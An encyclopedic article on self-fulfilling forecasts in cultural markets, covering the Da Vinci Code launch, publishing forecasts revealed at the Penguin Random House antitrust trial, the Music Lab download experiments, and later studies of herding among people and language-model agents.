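# Self-fulfilling forecasts in cultural markets and predictive AI

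## How a forecast can bring about what it predicts

A self-fulfilling forecast makes the outcome closer to what was predicted because people believe the forecast or act on it. Sociologists have looked for such forecasts in bank runs, classrooms and investment bubbles. They also occur in markets for cultural goods such as songs, books and films, where a few titles account for most sales and buyers cannot judge quality beforehand. A publisher who expects a book to be a bestseller prints many copies and pays to promote it, and a book on the front table of every shop is more likely to become a bestseller. The forecaster may be an editor, a buyer for a chain of shops or a computer program.

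The launch of Dan Brown's thriller *The Da Vinci Code* in March 2003 is unusually well documented. Brown was almost unknown, and the editor who acquired the book hoped to sell between 20,000 and 50,000 copies, according to *The Passion Of The Da Vinci Reader* (David, 2004). In the summer of 2002, Madeleine McIntosh, sales director at the publisher Doubleday, read part of the manuscript and passed it to her sales staff. Two months before the release, she told Publishers Weekly (2003) that it was "our book of the year".

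The publisher and booksellers then acted on that expectation, as Stephen Rubin, who ran Doubleday at the time, described in a memoir excerpted in *The Bookseller*. Doubleday ordered 10,000 advance copies for booksellers and reviewers, where 3,000 was normal even for a famous author, and announced a first printing of 60,000. The chain Barnes & Noble raised its order from 15,000 copies to 80,000. Its competitor Borders heard of this and raised its own. By publication day the shops held 230,000 copies and 1,200 floor displays. The book sold 23,000 copies in its first week and entered the *New York Times* list at number one.

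The most likely explanation is that the forecast gave the book its launch and that later sales grew because readers liked it. Nearly everyone who read an early copy seems to have loved it, so McIntosh may simply have been right, and the *New York Times* ran a rave review the day before publication. Rubin noted that most bestsellers start high and fall, but this one climbed, and its best week came 34 weeks after publication. Promotion such as floor displays can explain strong sales in the first week, but it is a poor explanation for a peak that late, or for the 6.1 million copies that David counted in print after a year. Italie reports in *'Da Vinci Code' keeps on rolling* that Rubin told the Associated Press Doubleday had expected a huge success, but nothing on that scale. We can't know how well the book would have sold with a printing of 20,000.

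### Merton's definition and its critics

The sociologist Robert K. Merton named the general phenomenon in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which illustrates it with the story of a fictional bank in 1932. The Last National Bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent, and some depositors queue to withdraw their money. Others see the queue, believe the rumour and join it. No bank keeps enough cash on hand to repay everyone at once, so the bank fails and the rumour comes true.

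Merton defined the self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that evokes new behaviour, which "makes the originally false conception come true". The initial falsehood worried him because the prophet can later cite the course of events as proof of having been right all along. Merton called the result a "reign of error". He thought the pattern was unique to human affairs. Predicting the return of Halley's comet, for example, does not alter its orbit.

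The requirement that the belief be false works well for a solvent bank but less well for an unpublished novel. Before anyone has decided how many copies to print, there is no fact about how many will sell, so the prediction "this will be a bestseller" is not yet true or false. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, met the same difficulty in other cases and proposed that the belief need only be "false or arbitrary", where arbitrary means that a different belief would have created a different reality. The test is whether the outcome would change if the belief changed and everything else stayed the same. If it would not, the forecast was correct but not self-fulfilling.

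Biggs added a second condition, that at least some of the people involved mistakenly think the belief merely reflected the facts. Publishing only partly meets this condition, because Doubleday's staff knew that advance copies and displays sell books. A forecast that its own author sets out to fulfil is also close to being a plan. In the wider sense, though, a forecast is self-fulfilling as long as it influenced the outcome.

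A forecast may move sales only part of the way toward the number it predicts. Suppose a novel would sell 20,000 copies with ordinary treatment. Its publisher forecasts 80,000, spends accordingly, and sells 60,000. The forecast was 20,000 too high, yet it added 40,000 sales. Another publisher might forecast 20,000 for a similar book, treat it in the ordinary way, and be exactly right without having changed sales at all. Comparing forecasts with results therefore does not show how much the forecasts affected sales. Measuring that effect requires knowing what would have happened under a different forecast, which is why experiments matter so much on this subject.

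A self-defeating forecast moves the outcome away from the predicted one because people act on it. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote but did not pursue it. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) use two kinds of hospital software to contrast it with the self-fulfilling kind. One estimates which patients are likely to be readmitted soon after discharge; staff give those patients extra care, and fewer of them return. The other estimates which patients are likely to die; doctors may respond by withdrawing life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. The two cases differ in how people respond to the forecast. Similarly, a studio that expects a film to flop may prevent that by reshooting the ending, but may well bring it about by cutting the advertising.

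### Why cultural markets are a good place to look

The economist Richard Caves counted uncertainty about demand among the basic properties of the creative industries, citing the screenwriter William Goldman's slogan that "nobody knows anything". According to Caves (2006), in *Organization of Arts and Entertainment Industries*, uncertainty about what buyers will pay lasts until the producer has incurred all the costs and shown them the finished work. The producer cannot recover these sunk costs if the work fails. According to S&P Global's *Major studios shave film slate costs by 2.8% to help boost profit* (2026), Paramount's eight films of 2025 cost an average of $91.2 million each to make and another $34.7 million each to distribute and advertise domestically. S&P Global expects the eight to lose a combined $85.5 million.

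Someone has to commit that money based on a forecast. Caves pointed out that heavy spending on forecasting is consistent with "nobody knows", because when so much depends on telling good projects from bad ones, even a small improvement is worth a lot. Book publishers have a little more room for error than film studios because they can reprint. Publishers Weekly (2003) reported that Doubleday had gone back to press four times within about two weeks of releasing Brown's novel. But the advance, the first printing and the launch campaign all come before the first sale.

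The rewards, meanwhile, go to very few titles:

| Market | Titles | How success is distributed |
|---|---|---|
| Films from major US studios, 2025 | 97, including 19 re-releases | One film, *Zootopia 2*, accounts for $1.34 billion of an estimated $6.23 billion in profit |
| New print books from ten large US publishers, one year to 2022 | 45,571 | 0.4% sold 100,000 copies or more; about 66% sold fewer than 1,000 |
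| Tracks on audio streaming services, 2025 | 253 million | About 0.2% had a million streams or more; 88% had 1,000 or fewer |

The film figures are S&P Global's estimates over each film's commercial life. The book figures come from an analyst at the sales tracker BookScan. Friedman, who reports on the publishing business, warns that they leave out e-books, audiobooks and everything sold outside US shops and online retailers. The music figures are from Luminate's *2025 Year-End Music Report* (2026). According to Music Business Worldwide's *Music streaming platforms now host quarter of a BILLION tracks* (2026), tracks with between one million and 50 million streams, again about 0.2% of the total, accounted for roughly half of all listening.

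Forecasts can more easily bring about what they predict in such lopsided markets. Buyers who cannot judge quality rely on what other people seem to think, and early success then attracts more success regardless of quality, a process called cumulative advantage. A push that lifts a title into the top group is worth far more than the same push in a market where sales are evenly spread. The lopsidedness also makes anecdotes misleading. Every season brings new contenders for the breakout thriller, as Publishers Weekly observed in its article on Brown, but twenty years later people retell only the launches that worked.

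### The audience route and the producer route

A forecast can make a work popular by changing what people believe about its popularity. People hear that a song or a novel is going to be big, take this as a sign that it is good or that their friends will be talking about it, and choose it. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts tested a similar effect by showing visitors to an online music market false popularity rankings. For most songs, the false popularity became real, though the very best songs recovered.

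A popularity count, such as a download total, records what people have already chosen, whereas a forecast is about what they will choose. Evidence about counts is still relevant to forecasts, because both influence an audience by changing its beliefs about what other people like. Experiments with counts measure how strongly choices respond to such beliefs, but not how readily people believe a forecast. A listener may reasonably trust a record of 10,000 downloads more than a prediction of them in a press release.

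Forecasts can also work through producers, a route those experiments do not test. Studios, publishers and record companies use forecasts to decide what to make (called greenlighting in the film business), what budget to give it and how to promote it. A forecast can therefore change the outcome even if no buyer ever hears of the forecast.

The best public evidence on this route comes from an antitrust trial. In November 2021 the US government sued to stop Penguin Random House, the largest American book publisher, from buying its competitor Simon & Schuster. At the trial in August 2022, executives explained under oath how they choose books. The US District Court for the District of Columbia described the process in *United States of America v. Bertelsmann SE & Co. KGaA* (2022). An editor who wants a book first estimates its sales, mainly from the sales of comparable titles. That estimate is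 the most important input to a profit-and-loss statement, which helps determine the size of the advance, a payment to the author against future royalties. Later the publisher prints more copies of the books it expects to do well, sends out more review copies and arranges longer tours. On average, the two companies spent under $10,000 on marketing a book with an advance below $250,000, and between $40,000 and $90,000 on a book with an advance above that amount.

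One division, Crown, had written the link down as a rule. Books with expected sales above 25,000 copies, or an advance above $150,000, were to get a dedicated publicist, a tour of 5 to 15 cities and a national media campaign. Books below both thresholds were to get a contact in the publicity department and a small tour, if any. Under such a rule, a bidding war alone can qualify a book for a campaign by raising its advance and its expected sales. One publisher testified to a "kind of auction fever" in which editors raise their own sales expectations because competitors are bidding, and in one auction the price rose from $300,000 to $1.5 million over seven rounds.

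Trade reports describe the same thing on a smaller scale. Publishers Weekly (2014) reported that excitement at a sales conference and one colleague's email led Grand Central Publishing to raise a novel's first printing to 100,000 copies and its marketing budget to six figures before any reader had bought the book. Little, Brown paid $2 million for Elizabeth Kostova's first novel, *The Historian*, and spent $500,000 promoting it. In 2005 it became the first debut to reach the *New York Times* list in its first week, according to Publishers Weekly (2020), and other publishers have since tried to copy the formula.

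Books with high advances do tend to sell well, and the US District Court for the District of Columbia took this as a sign that publishers' estimates are reasonably reliable. That was enough for the legal question of whether publishers recognise a distinct class of expected top sellers. It does not show how much of the books' success comes from the promotion they receive, because the same correlation would appear if publishers picked books blindly and promotion accounted for all the sales. It is not believable that promotion explains all of the success or none of it. A confident forecast is not necessary for success, since Stephen King's *Carrie* became a bestseller that nobody had expected. Nor is it sufficient, since more than 85% of contracts for expected top sellers never earn back the advance in royalties. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because for most books the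 publisher starts to profit at around 70% of that point.

The forecast may also sometimes come after the decision. Fortune (2022) reported from the trial that Brian Tart, the publisher of Penguin Books, agreed with the judge that the profit-and-loss statements are "really fake". If editors sometimes choose the number to justify a book they already want, their enthusiasm drives the decision, and they use the spreadsheet only to convey it to the people who set the budget. Tart had also passed on bidding for Marie Kondo's *The Life-Changing Magic of Tidying Up*, which sold more than a million copies for another publisher. Researchers can check his decision against the book's sales only because someone else published it. When every publisher turns a manuscript down, it sells nothing, and nobody learns whether they were wrong.

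The two routes often combine. Doubleday expected Brown's novel to sell well, so it put an enormous number of copies in shops. This helped make the book number one, and its place on the list showed later buyers that it was popular.

### Predictive AI, base rates and calibration

Predictive AI learns from past cases to forecast an outcome rather than generate content. For example, a program might estimate a film's box office from the cast, genre and budget of earlier films. Such forecasts can bring about what they predict, just as an editor's can. Fybish and Susnjak describe a bank whose scoring model rates an applicant as likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk, and the higher payments push the applicant into default. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction, and its mathematics centres on fixed points, which are forecasts that prove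 correct once people have acted on them.

Judging any forecaster, human or software, also requires an understanding of base rates and calibration. A base rate is how often something happens across a whole class of cases, before anything is known about the particular case. At the 2022 trial, the base rate for a book making a profit was 35%. Calibration is how closely forecast probabilities match actual frequencies. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 200 books a 30% chance of making a profit, about 60 of them will. A forecaster who gave every book a 35% chance would be well calibrated but wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

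Well-calibrated forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose a publisher has 200 equally good novels, each with a 10% chance of selling 10,000 copies if left alone and a 40% chance if promoted. The publisher picks 100 at random, forecasts a 40% chance for each and promotes them. It forecasts 10% for the others and leaves them alone. About 40 of the promoted novels and about 10 of the others sell 10,000 copies, so the forecasts are almost perfectly calibrated. Anyone who studied the sales records would conclude that the publisher could tell good novels from bad ones, even though all 200 were equally good.

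## Laboratory markets for songs and images

Between October 2004 and March 2005, Salganik, Dodds and Watts at Columbia University ran Music Lab, a website that gave away songs by unknown bands. They ran several separate copies of this small market side by side. This came close to an experiment no publisher can do, which is to release the same novel twice with a different forecast each time and compare the results. They published their findings in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006).

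### The Music Lab experiments

The researchers needed songs that nobody had heard, so that visitors would arrive without opinions about them. They drew about 200 bands at random from the paying members of a music-hosting site and dropped those that had toured widely or whose web pages had heavy traffic. They wrote to 133 bands, and 51 agreed to take part. The researchers used one song from each of 48 bands, because that was how many fitted on one screen. A student radio DJ and a music editor recognised none of them. The researchers also asked visitors whether they had heard of the three spare bands and of Peter on Fire, a band that did not exist. For two of the spare bands, fewer visitors said yes than did for Peter on Fire.

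Most of the 14,341 participants came from a website popular with American teenagers. Each saw a menu of 48 songs with the names of the bands. Visitors clicked on a title to hear the song, rated it from one to five stars, and could then download it for free. The site randomly assigned visitors to an independent condition or to one of eight "worlds". Those in the independent condition learned nothing about anyone else's choices, while those in a world saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world started from zero and kept its own counts, so the same market developed separately eight times. Each world had about 700 visitors, and the independent condition had about 1,400.

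The researchers ran this design twice. In experiment 1, with 7,149 participants, the songs appeared in a grid of three columns and 16 rows, in a different random order for each visitor. In experiment 2, with 7,192 participants, the songs appeared in a single column, and visitors to the eight worlds saw them sorted from most to least downloaded.

Visitors noticed the counts. Salganik and Watts reported in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (2009) that visitors in experiment 1 had about a 20% chance of playing whichever song was then the most popular, compared with about 7% for a song of average popularity. In experiment 2, the chance was almost 50% for the top song and about 5% for a song in the middle of the list. The average visitor played fewer than four songs, and the median visitor played one and downloaded none.

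### Inequality and unpredictability

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's success by its market share, its downloads divided by all downloads in the same world. With 48 songs, the average share is always about 2.1%.

For inequality they used the Gini coefficient, which economists apply to incomes. It is the average gap between the market shares of two randomly chosen songs, on a scale where 0 means that every song has the same share and a value close to 1 means that one song has nearly everything. If there are S songs and mᵢ is the market share of song i, then

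G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / 2S

where both sums run over all the songs.

Their measure of unpredictability compares the same song across worlds. Eight worlds make 28 pairs. For each pair, take the gap between the song's two market shares, and then average the 28 gaps. If mᵢⱼ is the share of song i in world j, the unpredictability of that song is

uᵢ = Σ |mᵢⱼ − mᵢₖ| / 28

where the sum runs over all pairs of worlds j and k. The figure for the whole market, U, is the average of uᵢ over the 48 songs. A song with the same share in every world scores zero. The independent condition had only one group of visitors, so the researchers split it at random into two halves, compared the halves, and repeated this 1,000 times. They had made the group twice as large as a world for this purpose.

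The averages in this table are from *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012), a reanalysis of the data. The ranges are from Salganik and Watts.

| Measure | Experiment 1 (grid) | Experiment 2 (single column) |
|---|---|---|
| Gini, counts hidden | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Gini, counts shown | 0.35 (worlds from 0.28 to 0.42) | 0.51 (worlds from 0.45 to 0.56) |
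| Unpredictability, counts hidden | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Unpredictability, counts shown | 0.008 | 0.013 |

In both experiments, all eight worlds were more unequal than the independent condition, and even the most equal world of experiment 2 was more unequal than any world of experiment 1. Salganik and Watts compared that difference to the one between income inequality in France and in Nigeria at the time. Unpredictability also rose by about 50% from experiment 1 to experiment 2, though this result is less certain, since chance alone would produce a rise that large about 6% of the time. In experiment 2, a song's share differed between two worlds by an average of 1.3 percentage points, which is large relative to the average share of 2.1%.

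The ranked list both made popularity more visible and put popular songs where people click first. Krumme and colleagues found that visitors favoured the top of the list even in the independent condition, where the order was random. Some of the extra inequality in experiment 2 therefore comes from placement alone. Bestseller tables and music charts also combine the two effects, so the design is realistic, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

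A song's success depended partly on its appeal, which Salganik and Watts define as its market share in the independent condition, where people could not see what others chose. The songs with the most appeal rarely did badly and those with the least rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Van de Rijt pointed out in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019) that the same song finished first in seven of the eight worlds in experiment 2. Its first place was much easier to predict than its share of the downloads.

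### Why identical worlds limit every forecaster

The eight worlds had the same songs, the same starting point and visitors drawn at random from the same pool. A forecaster could not tell them apart beforehand, so would have to make the same forecast for a song in every world. If a song ends with 2% of the downloads in one world and 6% in another, a forecast of 4% is off by two percentage points in both. A forecast of 2% is exactly right in the first world but off by four points in the second, so its average error is also two points. No single forecast can have a smaller average error than this, which is half the gap between the two results.

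By the same reasoning, any forecast's average error for song i across all eight worlds is at least uᵢ/2. In experiment 2, this minimum is about 0.6 percentage points per song, nearly a third of the average share, even for a forecaster who knows everything about the songs and the visitors' tastes. The same calculation gives 0.2 points for the independent condition, so chance differences between small groups account for some of the minimum error and social influence accounts for the rest.

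Salganik and Watts likened this inherent unpredictability to that of a die roll. Salganik and colleagues suggested that it explains why experts so often fail to pick hits, even though they may judge songs and audiences perfectly well. When people copy each other, a market does not simply add up their existing tastes. Each world would also have looked predictable in hindsight, because its visitors seemed to agree about which songs were good. Only comparison with the other seven worlds showed that they might have agreed on different songs.

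The size of the limit depends on what the forecaster predicts. Failure was easier to predict than success because songs with little appeal had small shares everywhere. Early leads tend to last, so a forecaster who waits for the first few hundred downloads can also do better than one who must commit before the start, as publishers and studios usually must. The limit applies only to forecasters who stay outside the market, since someone who can change the counts that visitors see may be able to make a forecast come true.

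### What happened when the counts were false

*Leading the Herd Astray*, by Salganik and Watts, describes an experiment with false download counts that had 12,207 participants. After a set-up phase had produced genuine counts, the researchers divided the next 9,996 visitors among four markets. One continued with the true counts and one showed no counts. In the other two, the researchers reversed the ranking by swapping the counts of the first and last songs, the second and 47th, and so on through all 24 pairs. The most popular song, with 128 downloads, now showed 9 and sat at the bottom of the list, while the least popular, with 9, showed 128 and sat at the top. From then on, the site accurately added new downloads to the false totals.

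Most songs moved towards their false popularity, but the top song recovered in both inverted markets. According to van de Rijt, among the second half of visitors, the top song beat the song that had taken its place by 99 downloads to 58 in one market and by 75 to 74 in the other. Salganik and Watts projected, however, that the second-ranked song would finish 20th and 23rd in those markets instead of 5th.

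Those places are projections because the rankings were still moving when the experiment ended. To estimate where each song would have settled, the researchers extended the trends beyond the last visitor. It is doubtful that the trends would have continued, because a song's rate of downloads depends on its position. A song that climbs the list gets more attention, and its downloads may speed up, so the second song might eventually have recovered much more than projected. It might also have stalled near the middle. The projection is reasonable evidence that the damage would have lasted a long time, but much weaker evidence that it would have been permanent.

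The inversion weakened the connection between what people liked and what became popular. The rank correlation between appeal and popularity was 0.82 in the market with true counts, but 0.40 and 0.45 in the inverted markets. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated.

Visitors to the inverted markets also downloaded fewer songs. The market with true counts had 2,898 downloads after the set-up phase, and the inverted markets had 2,197 and 2,160, about a quarter fewer from almost the same number of people. The project's data guide, Salganik's *Data from Success and Failure in Cultural Markets* (2008), allows a comparison with the market that showed no counts. Visitors downloaded slightly more songs with true counts (1.4 each) than with no counts (1.3), and the fewest with false counts (1.1). Visitors to the inverted markets also played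 about one song fewer than those who saw true counts, perhaps because the songs at the top disappointed them and they gave up.

The false counts were self-fulfilling for many songs, but not for the market as a whole. The inversion was far more extreme than anything a marketing department could arrange, because it misrepresented nearly every song at once. Inflating the count for a single song would mislead fewer people and probably harm the market less, but it might also be harder to notice. The researchers called their results "partial and speculative".

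### Trying a song and liking it

Before the inversion, Salganik and Watts had checked whether the earlier findings depended on using teenagers. In March and April 2005 they repeated experiment 2 with 2,930 people, recruited mainly by emailing participants in an unrelated study. The new participants were older, more of them were men, and fewer lived in the United States. They played twice as many songs and liked them less, giving an average of 2.6 stars instead of 3.3. Their tastes also differed, with a correlation of only 0.37 between a song's appeal in the two groups. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds of experiment 2 but came fifth and sixth with the new audience.

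Even so, success was again more unequal and less predictable when people could see the counts. Inequality in the two new worlds was about as high as in experiment 2, but unpredictability seemed lower. Salganik and Watts suspected that this was because people played more songs, so good ones were less likely to go unnoticed. However, two worlds gave them only one pair to compare. The repeat also overlaps with the inversion study. Salganik counts 27,267 participants across the whole project, and the figures add up only if the 2,930 include the people in the set-up phase of the inversion study.

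The idea that people miss good songs because they never try them is central to the model that Krumme and colleagues proposed. In their account a visitor makes two decisions. The first is which song to play, and it depends on how attractive the title is, where the song stands on the screen and how many downloads it shows. The second is whether to download the song after hearing it, and this depends only on the song. If Aᵢ is the attractiveness of the title, Vᵢ the advantage of its position and Dᵢ its current number of downloads, the chance that the next play goes to song i is

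Vᵢ (αAᵢ + Dᵢ) / Σⱼ Vⱼ (αAⱼ + Dⱼ)

Because the values of Aᵢ add up to 1, α acts like a number of imaginary downloads divided among the songs according to their titles before anyone arrives. Once real downloads outnumber the imaginary ones, popularity matters more than titles. The best fit was α = 900 for experiment 1 and α = 200 for experiment 2. Each world had about 1,000 downloads, so popularity began to matter more than titles only near the end of experiment 1, but after about a fifth of the downloads in experiment 2.

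With those values, the model comes close to the inequality and unpredictability that Salganik and colleagues measured. For example, it gives a Gini coefficient of 0.52 for experiment 2, where the measured value was 0.51. This is good evidence that influence on what people try is enough to produce the main results, but not that popularity has no influence on what people like. Krumme and colleagues based that stronger claim partly on the finding that songs people wanted to play were not especially likely to be downloaded once played, but this finding comes from the independent condition, where nobody saw any counts.

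One result of the inversion study also fits the stronger claim poorly. The false ranking steered people towards songs that earlier visitors had downloaded less, so a smaller share of plays should have ended in a download than in the market without counts. The share was about 17% in both. High counts may have made people slightly more willing to download a song, though the recovery of the best songs may also have hidden a drop in the share.

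If popularity mainly influences what people try, a forecast of success can help a good work get noticed but cannot do much for one that people dislike once they have tried it. Doubleday's forecast for *The Da Vinci Code* worked in roughly this way, by putting the book in front of people who then liked it. But people usually pay for books and cinema tickets before they know whether they like the work, so a forecast can increase sales even among people who end up disliking it.

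### Whether popularity corrects itself

Van de Rijt, a sociologist, argued that social influence is usually too weak to keep an inferior option on top. Suppose most people would choose B over A if left alone, but A gets an early lead by accident. For A to stay ahead, the chance that the next person chooses A must be at least as large as the share of people who have chosen it so far. If the chance is smaller, A's lead shrinks, which makes the next person even less likely to choose A.

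He gave an example in which 15% of people would choose A on their own, but 95% of the first group happen to choose it. If later people settle halfway between their own preference and the share they see, 55% of the next group will choose A. If the groups are the same size, the overall share then falls to 75%, and 45% of the third group choose A. If this continues, the share returns to 15%, because that is the only level at which each new group chooses A at the same rate as the people before it.

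He then reanalysed six earlier studies and found the same weakness in all of them. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people judged the length of lines after hearing everyone else in the room give the same wrong answer. They repeated that answer 37% of the time, but only 9% when one other person answered correctly. This is strong evidence of pressure to conform, but a crowd of such people would not keep repeating the error for long.

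Van de Rijt split the downloads in each of the original Music Lab worlds into an earlier and a later half and compared the songs' downloads in each half with their appeal. The rank correlation was higher in the later half in 15 of the 16 worlds. On average, it rose from about 0.63 to 0.78 in experiment 1 and from about 0.57 to 0.66 in experiment 2. The samples were too small to produce a perfect correlation, and even random samples from the independent condition reached only 0.79 and 0.75 in the later half. Self-correction was therefore almost complete in experiment 1 but not in experiment 2. In the inverted markets of 2008, the false advantage shrank in all 20 pairs where the inversion had favoured the less appealing song.

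None of these studies ran long enough to show how the process ends, so van de Rijt ran a new one. He paid 5,068 people a dollar each to answer seven two-option questions on subjects such as wallpaper, modern art, music and which of two film stars would make a better candidate. Among people who saw no information about others' choices, between 31% and 41% chose the less popular option. He then gave that option a false lead of about 93% to 7%. The first 100 people to see the false counts chose it about half the time on average. Later people chose it less and less, and the better-liked option ended up ahead on all seven questions. On the music question, 40.3% of those who saw counts chose the less popular option, compared with 40.7% of those who saw none.

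This is convincing for a choice between two options that are both on the screen, but less so for a market with thousands of titles. If popularity works mainly by deciding what people try, as in the model of Krumme and colleagues, then showing everyone both options removes most of its effect. Van de Rijt tested this in a further condition, where 550 people saw only what two randomly chosen predecessors had picked. If both had picked the same option, the software recorded that choice automatically. In this condition, the weaker option took over permanently on two of the seven questions. He concluded that inferior works are more likely to stay popular because people cannot easily get at the alternatives than because they want to follow the crowd.

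The correction also affects the order of the songs more than the size of their success. When Krumme and colleagues ran their model of experiment 2 for 100,000 plays, about 40 times as many as in one of the experiment's actual worlds, unpredictability fell only from about 0.012 to 0.008, and the Gini coefficient rose to 0.69. In a simulated market without counts, unpredictability almost vanished. Success can stay unpredictable even if the order corrects itself, because the best song could finish first in every world and still have twice the share in one that it has in another. That difference matters to a publisher because it decides whether a large advance pays off.

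Van de Rijt acknowledged that the market may take so long to correct a misleading start that people can make or lose a lot of money in the meantime. A film has a few weeks in cinemas, and shops return books that do not sell. For such goods, a misleading start that the market would eventually correct may be as bad as one it never corrects.

### AI agents as the audience

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Music Lab design with software in place of listeners. It used 13 large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, to create 168,480 agents, each with an invented age, gender, country and taste in music. Each agent saw the titles of 48 songs newly generated by another AI system, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which of them to recommend. Each model's agents were divided into one independent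 world of 1,440 agents and 16 worlds of 720 agents with visible recommendation counts. Eight of these 16 worlds listed the titles in random order, and the other eight ranked them by popularity.

Most models followed the crowd more than people had. Hashemi and colleagues measured how far the distribution of recommendations moved from the one in the independent world. On average, it moved about nine times as far as in the human data when the list was random, and about four times as far when it was ranked. Models differed widely. With a ranked list, GPT-5's shift was close to the human figure, while that of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, was more than eight times as large.

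They also checked whether the final market shares resembled the choices of the first 30 participants or those of the independent group. The table gives both correlations.

| Audience | Random list: first 30 | Random list: independent group | Ranked list: first 30 | Ranked list: independent group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Music Lab) | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Five reasoning models, average | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
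| Eight other models, average | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.79 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

With a ranked list, the first 30 Gemma agents determined almost the entire outcome, and the model's independent preferences had little effect. For the better models, a high correlation with the first 30 is weaker evidence that early agents influenced later ones. Agents running on the same model tend to agree anyway, so any 30 of them are a good sample of the rest.

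Popularity also moved towards appeal much less reliably among the agents than among people, where it did so in 15 of 16 worlds. With agents it moved in both directions, and the average change with a ranked list was close to zero. The agents herded less when they could read 12 songs instead of four, which fits the suspicion that people in the 2005 repeat were more predictable because they played more songs.

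The comparison with people is rough because the agents read lyrics but heard no music, recommended songs, whereas people had downloaded them for themselves, and always chose exactly four. Hashemi and colleagues say that only a matching experiment with people could rule out these differences as the cause. Comparing the models with each other is safer because they all had the same task. More capable models generally herded less, with a correlation of −0.85 between a model's score on a general ability index and its drift from independent choice in ranked lists. The 13 models did not include the strongest of late 2026, which may therefore do better. However, the more capable models in the study were not reliably better at correcting a false start.

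### When the audience also makes the goods

In all of these experiments the songs were fixed in advance, so popularity could change what people chose but not what anyone made. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) let participants both choose pictures and make new ones. They recruited 1,008 people and set up 128 separate markets for black-and-white pictures of 16 by 16 pixels. A participant saw up to 12 of the latest pictures in a market, chose one, changed between 1 and 24 of its pixels and added the result to the market. The next participant then did the same, and this continued for 60 generations. Participants were trying to make pictures that later participants would choose to build on.

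In half of the markets, participants could see how often others had already chosen each picture. Each of these markets was paired with one that began with the same picture but showed no counts. Popularity posed more of a dilemma here than in Music Lab, because a popular picture was known to appeal to people, but anyone who built on it would have to compete with many similar pictures.

The markets with counts were less diverse. Their pictures had more recent common ancestors, shared more pixels and were closer in meaning, according to software that compares images. The pictures also moved away from their starting points more slowly. Success was more unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.69, compared with 0.61 in the markets without counts. Gautheron and colleagues estimated from the pattern of choices that people who could see counts often picked one of the most popular pictures, while people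 who could not almost never favoured popular pictures as such. Picking popular pictures mostly replaced random picking, and people seemed to judge the pictures on their merits about as often in both conditions.

The counts were also associated with the kinds of edits people made. A separate group of people compared each picture with the one it came from and classified the edit. In markets with counts, the odds of an edit that turned the picture into something fundamentally different were 16% lower (odds ratio 0.84), and the odds of an edit that extended an existing pattern were 18% higher (odds ratio 1.18). Both effects are modest, and their cause is uncertain. Participants may have become more cautious when they saw what was popular, or popular pictures may have lent themselves to small changes.

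Another 486 people rated the pictures for quality. For the first 48 generations, pictures from markets with counts scored lower on beauty and creativity. After that the gap narrowed and may have reversed. Gautheron and colleagues plausibly suggest that bold editing helps early on, when the pictures are poor and most changes improve them, while caution works better once the pictures are good and most changes make them worse. A simple simulation produces the same pattern. However, the reversal may be due to chance, since the evidence for it falls well short of the usual statistical standard (p = 0.14). A longer experiment could show whether it is real.

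The result suggests a risk for publishers and studios that the Music Lab studies could not detect. Editors who rely on comparable titles favour books that resemble earlier successes. If writers respond by producing more such books, the forecasts may become more accurate only because the books have become more alike. The picture markets do not test this directly, because participants saw past choices rather than forecasts and never learned how their own pictures had done.

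### Marketing, money and published forecasts

Nobody in these markets could advertise a song or withdraw one that started badly, and every song had the same space on the screen apart from its place in the list. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be much stronger in real markets, where marketing, critics and the press reinforce it. They also pointed out that their visitors could take part only once and could not discuss the songs. But real audiences also have information that these visitors lacked, such as recommendations from friends whose taste they know, and some of it may help a good work recover.

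The songs were also free. A bad choice wasted a few minutes of a visitor's time, whereas a bad choice at the cinema wastes an evening and the price of a ticket. Higher stakes might lead people to rely more on what others have chosen, or to look more carefully for themselves. Neither the song experiments nor the picture experiment shows which. Producers had no money at stake either. A record company that expects a song to fail can refuse to release it, and then the song has no chance to recover as the best song did in the inverted markets. The nearest equivalent in these studies is van de Rijt's condition in which people could not see the less popular option, and there the weaker option sometimes won permanently.

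Finally, none of the participants saw a forecast. A published forecast arrives before anyone has chosen, when a small effect has the most time to grow. Its influence may also depend on whether the forecaster has a good record or something to sell. Studies of planted downloads and of errors in bestseller lists come closer to testing how forecasts affect choices in real markets, where buyers spend their own money.

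## Field experiments and accidents in real markets

In real markets, people choose for their own reasons and often spend their own money. To learn how a signal of success affects these choices, researchers can change the signal themselves or wait for someone to report it incorrectly. For *Hits and Misses* (1996), Hanson and Putler inflated the download counts of randomly chosen software. Random choice matters because popular programs are often better. If chance decides which counts go up, quality cannot explain a difference in later downloads. *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues, 2016) cites this study among several experiments that used random assignment to detect positive feedback in a naturally occurring online setting.

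### Visibility and belief

A signal of success can change what people believe about a work. It can also change whether they come across it, because shops put bestsellers by the door and websites sort by popularity. Belief and visibility rose and fell together in Music Lab's ranked lists, as they do in most real markets.

If sales depend mostly on what buyers believe, a confident prediction in a newspaper could raise them by itself. If they depend mostly on visibility, a prediction matters mainly when it persuades someone who controls shelves, screens or playlists. A false download count affects belief, and also visibility if the site sorts its programs by downloads.

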